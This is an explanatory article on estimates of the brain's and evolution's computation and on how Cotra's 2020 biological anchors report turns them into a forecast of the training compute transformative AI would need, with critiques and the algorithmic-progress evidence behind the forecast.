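# Whether brain and evolution compute estimates constrain the requirements for AGI

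## What brain and evolution compute estimates measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and the human brain is the only existing system that does. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to estimate how much computation the brain performs, hoping to learn how powerful a computer would need to be to match it. Some later estimates cover the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, or the computation that all animal nervous systems performed while natural selection was producing humans. Several forecasters have used these numbers as guides to how much computation AGI will need. Critics think the numbers have almost no bearing on AGI's requirements, because engineers will not build minds the way biology did.

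### Computation, training and running

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A FLOP count measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed, and the two are easy to confuse. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a survey for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the V100, a processor that then cost around $10,000, at about 1e14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a budget of about $1 billion, reached about 4e17 FLOP/s.

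Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition, and the numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. These start at random values, and a training program adjusts them by gradient descent. The program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. Training repeats this over a vast number of examples, so it takes far more computation than running the finished network on a new input, which requires only the arithmetic from input to output. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

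Memory and the speed at which a computer moves data often matter more in practice than FLOP. Carlsmith's estimates assume that both are adequate.

### Estimating the computation of one brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early estimate. The calculation in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its function fairly well and robot-vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so it needs about 100 million for a full image. The retina processes roughly ten images a second, so matching it takes about 1e9 instructions per second.

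Moravec needed a multiplier to get from the retina to the whole brain. He recounts in Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, that he scaled by the number of neurons for his 1988 book *Mind Children* and got 1e13 operations per second. A decade later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14. The neuron counts in his 1998 chapter (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) would give a multiplier of only a thousand, and so 1e12. The choice of scaling method can therefore change the estimate by a factor of a hundred, even if the figure for the retina stays the same. Moravec's 1e14 is also in instructions per second, which Grace (2015) converted to roughly 3e13 FLOP/s.

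The figure for the retina is based on detecting edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Carlsmith's shorter account of his findings, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares Moravec's number with neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells. Estimates based on those networks are 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina alone and 1e16 to 1e20 for the brain. Carlsmith puts little trust in these estimates, partly because a network may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

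Another approach counts events inside the brain. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which travel along a branching fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse can alter whether the receiving neuron fires. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average rate at which spikes reach each one gives the number of these events per second. Multiplying that by an assumed number of floating-point operations per event gives an estimate in FLOP/s.

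In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2e16 calculations per second. Carlsmith starts from as many synapses or more (1e14 to 1e15) but thinks the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, which yields 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per event gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's total is near the top of this range, even though he counts only one calculation per event, because his rate per connection is at least 200 times Carlsmith's.

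Better counts of synapses and spikes would resolve only part of the uncertainty in these estimates. It is harder to decide how much of what a cell does matters to thought. Neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron in a behaving animal turns its inputs into outputs, and they often do not know what task a group of cells is performing, so they cannot tell which details a simulation could omit. Kurzweil's later estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 depending on the level of detail. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book of that year, gives 1e16 calculations per second for reproducing what each region of the brain does, and 1e19 for simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection. Moravec had allowed about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real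 neuron, but he meant it for efficient programs that imitate the combined work of a thousand neurons at a time.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to the method that counts events at synapses. He judged that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s would plausibly cover those events, the neuron's "decision" whether to fire, the changes by which the brain learns, and other signalling such as slower chemical messages. As a check, he scaled up from an image classifier that would use about 1e10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, guessing what share of the brain does comparable work and how far the classifier falls short of human vision. The results range from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, though he calls his guesses "very made-up".

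Carlsmith also used physics to estimate an upper bound. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7e21 standard FLOP/s. The brain need not work by anything like standard FLOP, so this is not a strict limit on the compute needed to match it, but Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher. He also mentions, without vetting it, a comparison of how fast brains and computers move information, which gives figures from about 1e14 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

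Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 1e21. These figures differ by a factor of a million, and he warns that his choice of experts may have biased the result towards low numbers. He also distinguishes between how much compute is enough and the minimum required. Even a perfect measurement of the brain would leave that minimum unknown, because a better design might need less compute, and it would not show how to build a system that does what the brain does.

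### A rate and two totals

The estimates so far are speeds, which bear on the compute needed to run a mind once it exists. If 1e15 FLOP/s is right, Fugaku could run several hundred programs as demanding as a human brain, provided that somebody had written or trained one.

Training compute is a total number of operations, and biology offers more than one total to compare it with. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, considered two in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. For a human lifetime, she multiplies the brain's estimated rate of 1e15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which she takes as the time from infancy to peak productivity. This gives 1e24 FLOP. For evolution, she estimates the rate of computation in all animal nervous systems at a typical moment and multiplies it by the time since neurons first appeared, which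 gives about 1e41 FLOP. At Fugaku's speed, the lifetime total would take about a month, and the evolutionary total would take more than half a million times the age of the universe.

The lifetime and evolution estimates differ by seventeen orders of magnitude because they measure different things. The lifetime estimate covers the computation a brain performs as it learns, but not the computation that went into finding the brain's design. That design may give a newborn some knowledge of what faces look like, how languages are structured and how objects behave. The lifetime estimate is therefore a sensible guide to training compute only if engineers can build a learner about as good as an infant. The evolution estimate includes the search for the design, so it is a sensible guide only if engineers search about as inefficiently as natural selection did. Choosing between the two requires a guess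 about how much of that search researchers can skip. Cotra doubted that either was the best guide, and relied more on estimates that start from the brain's rate of computation and use the behaviour of existing neural networks to calculate how much compute training would need.

### From estimates to forecasts

The early forecasts used the rate alone. Moravec plotted the falling price of computing power to find when 1e13 operations per second would become affordable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reads him as predicting human-level AI around 2010, and uses that date in an invented dialogue with Moravec in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec's own writings give later dates. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) places robots that reason like humans in the decade from 2030 to 2040, and in a 2004 account he recalls a forecast that a $10,000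 computer would reach 1e13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030.

Moravec notes that several supercomputers had passed 1e13, the brain's estimated speed, by the early 2000s, one of them built from 1,100 Macintosh machines for about six million dollars. Nothing like a human mind followed, so reaching that speed is not sufficient to produce one. This does not quite refute Moravec, who had argued that nobody would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person and that progress would wait for cheap machines.

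In 2001, Kurzweil expected that by around 2023 a $1,000 computer would match his estimate of the brain's computing capacity, 2e16 calculations per second. He called such hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and hoped to get the software by scanning brains in detail and copying their design.

Evolution entered the argument as a way to estimate the compute needed to create intelligence as well as to run it. Yudkowsky recalls that in about 2006 someone on the internet added up the operations of all the brains that came before modern humans and concluded that AGI was a long way off. The total was something like 1e43, though he has forgotten the exact figure. Yudkowsky rejected this argument for the same reason he rejected Moravec's.

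Cotra's 2020 report was a far more elaborate attempt. It was written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive because it makes grants to reduce the risks. The report is a draft and does not state the organisation's official view. It gives a probability distribution over the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the world as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 dialogue, arguing that human biology supplies "a single not-very-useful data point" about how much computing evolution needed, and that evolution's methods were quite unlike ours. Holden Karnofsky, who is not a neutral party because he co-founded Open Philanthropy, summarised Cotra's work for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* and called it the best method available for estimating when transformative AI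 will come. He later defended it on narrower grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

Cotra and Yudkowsky disagree about whether any of these biological quantities constrains the compute requirement for AGI, which is the least training compute that would produce AGI given what people know at a stated date. Both agree that the requirement falls as methods improve. Cotra thinks biology can help set a starting point from which to estimate the fall. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how the requirement changes over time, and that biology does not establish its level at any date. A number that is useless as a central estimate might still provide a weaker constraint as an upper limit, so evidence against one use need not count against the other.

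## How the 2020 report turned biological quantities into a distribution over training compute

Cotra estimated how much compute researchers would have needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, meaning a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were at work. She assumed that the researchers would have two to five years to design the training run and all the data and simulated environments they wanted, but could use only the architectures and algorithms of 2020 or what they could develop from them in that time. Her answer is a probability distribution, which she said in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She built it from six hypotheses about how biology relates to training compute. The three neural-network hypotheses, which start from the brain's computing speed, together have 65%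 of the weight.

### From the brain's speed to the size of a model

Cotra estimated that a transformative model would use about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to read about three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person, on a thousand times the hardware, uses the same number of FLOP per subjective second as one that reads at human speed.

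The factor of ten is the net result of two guesses that Cotra described in the interview. She thought that a transformative model might need a tenth of the brain's compute because it need not do everything a brain does. But a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the report, found that engineered devices tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than their natural counterparts. This adjustment also ties the model's size to 2020. Cotra acknowledged that the argument for the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s could have been made at almost any time since 1950, when engineers' methods were much worse. She made the distribution for model size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would not change it much.

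Cotra next converted speed into a number of parameters. In a typical network, she writes, each parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP every time the network turns an input into an output. She expected a model working at human speed to do this between 0.1 and 10 times a second, a range she based on how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second, and a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra centred her estimate on 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many as in GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had trained by 2020.

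### The formula

Cotra estimates training compute with one equation:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α**

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train it, and H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds each data point takes. F × H is therefore the FLOP needed to process one data point.

The exponent α determines how quickly the data requirement grows with model size. Doubling the parameters doubles the data needed if α is 1, and raises it by about 74% at Cotra's central value of 0.8. Results in learning theory suggest a value near 1, but she also gave weight to empirical measurements. Her main source, she told Filan, was a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues of language models with between 100,000 and a billion parameters. GPT-3 extended the trend to 175 billion parameters. Applying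 it to 3e14 parameters still means extrapolating more than three orders of magnitude beyond the largest of these models.

This equation magnifies errors in the brain estimate, because training compute grows almost as the square of F. If F is ten times larger, P is also ten times larger, which multiplies the data by about six and the training compute by about 63. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, would therefore change the training compute estimate by about seven orders of magnitude even if every other input were certain.

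### Horizon length

Cotra counts one data point each time a model gets feedback on its performance. Her examples in the interview show how much the time between data points can vary. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback at every word. A model that plays ten-minute games of StarCraft, with only the result as feedback, gets it every ten minutes. A student who works on a hard problem and then looks up the answer might wait an hour. An animal whose only feedback is whether it reproduced waits for years.

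Training tasks in 2020 had short horizons, but the horizons were getting longer. Cotra estimates that models trained on Atari games in 2015 in effect optimized reward over the next seven seconds, while those trained on the strategy games Dota and StarCraft five years later optimized it over the next five to ten minutes. She therefore would not assume that a transformative model could learn from feedback as frequent as a language model's. In her report she calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

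Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently neural networks learn. Professional StarCraft players reach their level after a few years of practice, while DeepMind's StarCraft system, AlphaStar, trained on about 400,000 subjective years of play. A model that could take over a wide range of jobs would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as quickly as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers would design a learning algorithm that good by hand. She thought they would more likely use meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. Natural selection seems to have produced efficient learners over a vast number of generations, each lasting months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two similar models learns better, each data point for meta-learning could also take months or years.

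There are several ways around this. People can reward a step whose benefits come much later, as adults praise children for doing their homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Some long-term skills may also be simple enough to learn from very few examples. OpenAI's Dota system had a horizon of about two minutes but beat human players in games that last about twenty minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

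A realistic training run would mix short tasks with long ones, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose that developers devote a fixed share of the data to one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder to ten-second tasks, and so on up to a billion seconds. Cotra calculated that a share of 80% gives an effective horizon of about 15 minutes, and a share of 20% gives 4.4 years. She knew of no good way to choose between such mixtures, so she split the range into three hypotheses, each covering a factor of a thousand:

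- **Short horizon:** 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of about 32 seconds.
- **Medium horizon:** 1,000 to 1 million seconds, with a median of about 9 hours.
- **Long horizon:** 1 million to 1 billion seconds, with a median of about a year.

When Cotra wrote, nobody had studied horizon length directly. Later experiments on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, gave her some support. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that the compute needed still follows a power law in model size, with a similar exponent, and that the multiplier can vary a lot between environments. This fits the form of her equation but does not show what the multiplier would be for a transformative task. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating the compute for each phase of training separately and adding the estimates. Language models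 first learn to predict text, with a horizon of one word or word fragment, and are then trained further on human feedback, which arguably has a longer horizon. A long horizon would add much less compute if it applied only to a brief final phase.

### The short-horizon case in numbers

For the short-horizon hypothesis, F is 1e16, H is 32 and P is 3e14. Lukas Finnveden, who rebuilt the model for a discussion of *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), gives its central setting as about 1.6e11 data points for a model with a trillion parameters. With α at 0.8, that makes K about 40.

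Raising 3e14 to the power 0.8 gives about 3.8e11, and multiplying by 40 gives about 1.5e13 data points. Each takes 32 subjective seconds at 1e16 FLOP per second, or 3.2e17 FLOP. The total is about 5e30 FLOP.

Cotra's median is about 1e31, twice as much. Her computer model combines whole probability distributions, not just their central values, so an exact match would be surprising. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), rounds the number of parameters up to 1e15 and expresses the result as H × 1e30, or 3e31 for a horizon of 32 seconds. The choice of K makes a bigger difference. A worked example elsewhere in Cotra's report uses K = 1,700, which would raise the short-horizon figure to about 2e32.

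In 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported that language models make the best use of compute when data grows in proportion to parameters, which means an α of 1. Jacob Hilton, commenting on nostalgebraist's link to the paper, calculated that this raises Cotra's estimate tenfold for a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones. Finnveden also changed K to match the paper's figure of about 21 data points per parameter, and the median rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The estimate rises even though the finding let developers get better models from the same compute, because Cotra fixes the number of parameters by comparison with the brain. The developers in her calculation therefore cannot switch to a smaller model trained on more data, as the finding recommended.

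### The six hypotheses

The medians in this table are for 2020 methods. Each weight is Cotra's probability that the hypothesis describes the least compute that would have been enough.

| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from infancy to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed; feedback after seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
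| Genome | Brain's speed; as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed; feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's speed; feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than all of these | None | None | 10% |

The lifetime hypothesis does not use a parameter count or a horizon length. It starts from the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs in a billion seconds, which is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra did not think engineers could train a transformative model with so little compute in 2020, so she raised the figure a thousandfold, to 1e27 FLOP. She admits the size of the increase is somewhat arbitrary.

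Her main reason was that existing systems already needed far more experience than one person gets. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. OpenAI's Dota system trained on about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on about 10,000, yet none was close to transformative. Engineers would also have to find another way to supply whatever knowledge babies are born with. Finally, the increase had to be larger than the factor of ten she had applied to the model's speed, because a larger model needs more data as well as more computation per second. The distribution has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards higher numbers.

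The genome hypothesis keeps the speed of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second but cuts the parameter count to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact sets of instructions for growing brains, rather than through all possible brains, and that perhaps researchers could do the same. A model with far fewer parameters needs far fewer data points, so the median training compute is lower than for the medium-horizon hypothesis, even though Cotra assumed a horizon of one to 32 years.

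Cotra doubted that anyone could soon build such a model, because each parameter would have to account for millions of operations at every step. She gave the hypothesis some weight mainly because the genome might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons. But she also saw evidence against it. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so on this hypothesis developers could have spent two or three million dollars to train a small model that learns new video games as quickly as people do. They had tried meta-learning and had not achieved this. She estimated that the same project would cost about $200 million with an ordinary network, which would explain why nobody had done it.

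For evolution, Cotra left the median at the biological total, with a longer tail towards lower numbers.

### Ruling out what developers could already afford

Before combining the hypotheses, Cotra cut off their low ends. AlphaStar's training used about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if that much compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one, or AI would at least be earning far more than it was. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to roughly zero. Between 1e23 and 1e27, she reduced the probability by an amount that shrinks steadily on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 1e25 keeps about half its original probability. She made no reduction above 1e27, which would have cost billions of dollars in 2020.

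The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's, and less than 5% of any other's. It also raised the lifetime hypothesis's median from 1e27 to 1e28. Cotra counted the lost probability against the lifetime hypothesis again when she set its weight.

People who expected transformative AI within about five years told Cotra that she was trusting markets too much and nearly ruling out their view in advance. She accepted the second point in the interview but said she had not ruled their view out absolutely. Her argument is strong near 1e23 FLOP, since many companies could afford to spend a million dollars. It is weaker near 1e27 FLOP, because a company would have had to risk billions on a method that nobody had shown to work. Cotra also cut only the low end of the distribution, although the systems of 2020 should arguably have been less impressive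 than they were if that year's methods were fifteen orders of magnitude short of what was needed.

### Choosing the weights

Cotra treated the long-horizon hypothesis as a cautious default. It assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, data needs in line with past trends, and no shortcut for learning long-term skills. She thought there was an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She gave the medium-horizon hypothesis the most weight because she expected shortcuts to shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude but was less sure they could shorten it by five or six. The three hypotheses that need the least compute have a combined weight of 35%, and adding the medium-horizon one raises it to 65%, so the median of the combined distribution should be near 3e34 FLOP.

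These weights are subjective, and other people choose different ones. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* compares several sets. One of them gives the short-horizon hypothesis 40%, the lifetime hypothesis 16% and evolution only 3%. It is paired with the assumption that a transformative model would run at a tenth of the brain's speed, whereas Cotra assumed ten times the brain's speed. Cotra's rule of thumb is that one order of magnitude in speed corresponds to about two in training compute, so this change alone lowers the neural-network estimates by about four orders of magnitude.

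Cotra told Filan that giving all six hypotheses equal weight had little effect on her median forecast. It considerably changed the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years, the part of the forecast Open Philanthropy cared about most.

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to averaging the hypotheses. In the passage quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he points out that they contradict one another, though all are supposed to estimate the same quantity. The standard way to combine uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability distributions, which favours values that none of them makes too unlikely. The two methods give very different results when the distributions are far apart. Averaging two equally wide bell curves centred on 1e28 and 1e41 leaves two peaks, while multiplying them produces a single peak near 3e34,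 a value that might be improbable on either curve alone.

Commenters replied that the hypotheses describe different ways the world might be, rather than measurements, and that at most one is right, so a weighted average is correct. This fits Cotra's definition of the weights. But Roodman intended the multiplication mainly as a reason to ask which assumptions cause the disagreement. He preferred a single model with two levels of training, one for an individual network and one for the search through possible designs. The lifetime and evolution estimates would then be parts of one process.

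### Where the numbers come from

Biology supplies the brain's rate of computation, the time a person takes to mature, the size of the genome and the total computation done over evolution. The case for long horizons also draws on the generation times of animals. Machine learning supplies K, α, the ratio of FLOP to parameters, and the amount of compute used to train existing systems. The rest is Cotra's judgement about how far to adjust the biological figures, where to divide the horizon lengths, how strongly to rule out low estimates of training compute, and how much weight to give each hypothesis.

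In the interview, Cotra called the brain's FLOP/s the most important input, because it affects every hypothesis, and ranked horizon length second. But the three neural-network hypotheses, which she relied on most, all use the same estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, and their medians range from 1e31 to 1e38 only because they assume different horizon lengths. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach*, which describes another method of estimating training compute, criticises Cotra's model for having many free variables and a broad range of results.

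### The case for starting from biology

Cotra's main argument for forecasting with FLOP, which people can at least count, is that the obvious alternative is worse. Many people forecast AI by comparing what it could do some decades ago with what it can do now, and extending the line. Cotra calls this extrapolating "subjective impressiveness", and says that nobody can agree on what to measure. Someone who counts jobs might say that AI has automated 0.1% of them and has a thousand years to go, while someone who counts abilities might say that it has mastered vision, hearing, movement and language, and needs only a few years to combine them. Others expect it to match a bee, then a fish, then a bird, or else a baby, then a toddler, then a schoolchild.

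Cotra also uses the brain to set a target, which is a program that could do any job a person can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thinks that such a virtual human would clearly be enough to transform the economy, and that a far less capable program would not. The target is useful even if researchers never build anything that resembles a person. It gives a rough idea of how capable a system has to be, and the brain shows that a machine performing a certain amount of computation can be that capable.

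Filan asked whether using biology made a very uncertain forecast look more precise than it was. Cotra replied that people who extrapolate from impressiveness are usually more confident than she is because each of them picks one measure and ignores the others. She said that anyone who took all the measures seriously would be less certain than she is. This is a good reason to prefer her method to extrapolating from impressiveness, but it does not show that the brain's FLOP/s is the right quantity to count.

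Cotra offers one check on her estimates. If they are about right, the largest models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw nothing that obviously contradicted this. If the true requirement were ten orders of magnitude higher, those models should have fallen well short of a fruit fly, and if it were ten orders lower, they should have rivalled primates or large birds. The check can catch only very large errors. It also requires a subjective judgment about whether a model that writes English is more capable than a bee, and Cotra had turned to biology to avoid that sort of comparison.

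## How the report lets the requirement fall over time

Cotra's distribution assumes the methods of 2020. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, so she moves the distribution downward year by year. She compares it with a forecast of how much compute the best-funded project could buy, an amount that grows as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. The probability that a transformative model is affordable in a given year is the share of that year's distribution that falls below the forecast amount.

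### Halving times and limits

Each hypothesis has its own rate of improvement and its own limit on how far the requirement can fall by 2100.

| Hypothesis | Median with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest total reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
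| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The requirement falls at a nearly constant exponential rate at first, then levels off as it approaches the limit. Cotra chose separate values for each hypothesis because researchers would have less waste to remove if the requirement started low. Further reductions should be hard to find if 1e28 FLOP would already have been enough in 2020, but plentiful if the methods of 2020 needed 1e41.

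The limits on how far the requirement can fall are strong assumptions. The median requirement falls no lower than 1e26 FLOP under the lifetime hypothesis and 1e36 FLOP under the evolution hypothesis. Even the lower figure is a hundred times her estimate of 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime. She therefore expects, at least at the median of each hypothesis, that researchers won't find a learner that needs as little compute as the brain this century.

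Epoch AI summarises Cotra's rates as a doubling of efficiency every two to three years. If the requirement halves every 2.5 years from 2020, the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP falls by a factor of 16 to about 1.9e33 by 2030, and by a factor of 256 to about 1.2e32 by 2040. Cotra's halving times apply to the years from 2025, and if the requirement does not fall before then, both results are four times higher.

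If the requirement halved every 16 months, the rate in Cotra's main source, it would fall from 3e34 to about 1.7e32 by 2030 and 9e29 by 2040. The 2040 figure is less than a hundredth of what a 2.5-year halving time gives for the same year. Cotra's model could not produce a figure that low, because its medium-horizon requirement cannot fall below 3e31.

### The ImageNet measurement

That source is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a study by two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown. They held performance fixed and measured how much less computation it took to reach as methods improved. Their target was the performance of AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet was trained to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and in their version the correct label was among its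 five best guesses 79.1% of the time.

The researchers took open-source versions of well-known networks from the following years, trained each from scratch, and noted when it first matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the compute needed by the most efficient networks over the period fit a trend of halving every 16 months. By comparison, Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

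Most of EfficientNet's saving over AlexNet came from needing 22 times fewer passes through the photographs. Each pass also took half as much arithmetic. GoogLeNet, an earlier record holder, used more than twice as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes.

Details of the training procedure affect these numbers. Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly parameter adjustments shrink during training, and this alone often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold. The halving time is less sensitive to such details, since a 30-fold saving would lengthen it by only about two months.

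The study also measured a few other tasks. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a better image classifier, fell tenfold in four years, halving every 17 months. For machine translation, it fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. It fell faster still for the games of Go and Dota, but each of those reductions came from a single research group over a year or less.

The 44-fold figure may also understate progress even on images. It measures savings only from the point when AlexNet reached its accuracy, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet saved compared with earlier methods. Nobody knows how much compute those methods would have needed to do as well, and they might never have done so with a practical amount. Hernandez and Brown suggest that advances like this, which make a new ability possible, could be worth a factor of 100 or more. This matters for Cotra's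 use of the study because a transformative model would be a new ability, and the relevant savings are those researchers make before anybody has built it.

### Why Cotra assumed slower progress

Cotra had two other sources. The first, which Hernandez and Brown also discuss, compared commercial software for solving optimization problems. The time needed to solve a set of 1,892 problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months for 21 years, though the head of one of the software companies designed the test. The second was Grace's 2013 review of progress in six areas, including chess and Go. Cotra did not examine it in detail, because it mostly predates deep learning and does not report its results as savings in compute. She relied on Christiano, who read it as showing that compute requirements had halved every 13 to 36 months.

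Her own halving times, 24 to 42 months, are longer than most of this evidence suggests. She gave three reasons for the difference:

- The measurements come from narrow problems with clear scores, which large groups of researchers could work on directly.
- Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can measure improvements against one. Savings have to come indirectly, for instance when a better way to train image classifiers also turns out to help a more general system.
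- A transformative model may depend on several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, and halving the total may require progress on all of them.

The ImageNet study offers some evidence against the second reason. Hernandez and Brown attribute most of the savings to techniques that are not specific to images, such as normalising the signals inside a network and adding connections that skip layers. Such techniques could plausibly help a more general system too. But they also say the techniques might bring only small gains on other tasks, including some kinds of reasoning.

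Ajeya Cotra acknowledged that these numbers had little support. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main component of the model. She saw "massive room for judgment" in how much to lengthen the halving times, and expected many readers to choose other values, some of them shorter. When she announced the draft, she warned that its estimates were still changing and that many inputs were not well determined.

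Cotra did not explain how she got from the measured rates to her own. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) guesses that Cotra multiplied the halving times by about 1.7, which would turn 14 months into two years. Hadshar also compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, in which about 30 people with strong forecasting records predicted how training efficiency on ImageNet would improve. Their median answers imply a halving every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030. Multiplying that by 1.7 gives 2.7 years, well within Cotra's range.

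Hadshar found that switching between 1.6 and 2.7 years made little difference to the output of Cotra's model when it also used the tournament's forecasts for chip prices and spending. The model's limits on the total reduction are probably part of the reason. If the reduction cannot exceed a factor of a thousand, a faster rate only makes it happen sooner. The rate would matter more in a model without limits, or if real progress were much faster than either figure. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts the measured rate at about threefold a year, against the 30% a year it attributes to Cotra.

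### Breakthroughs

The halving times represent steady improvements to architectures and learning algorithms. Cotra treats breakthroughs separately, by which she means discoveries that make it broadly feasible to train a transformative model when it would otherwise have been impossible or astronomically expensive. No halving time can represent such a discovery, because halving an impossible requirement does not make it feasible.

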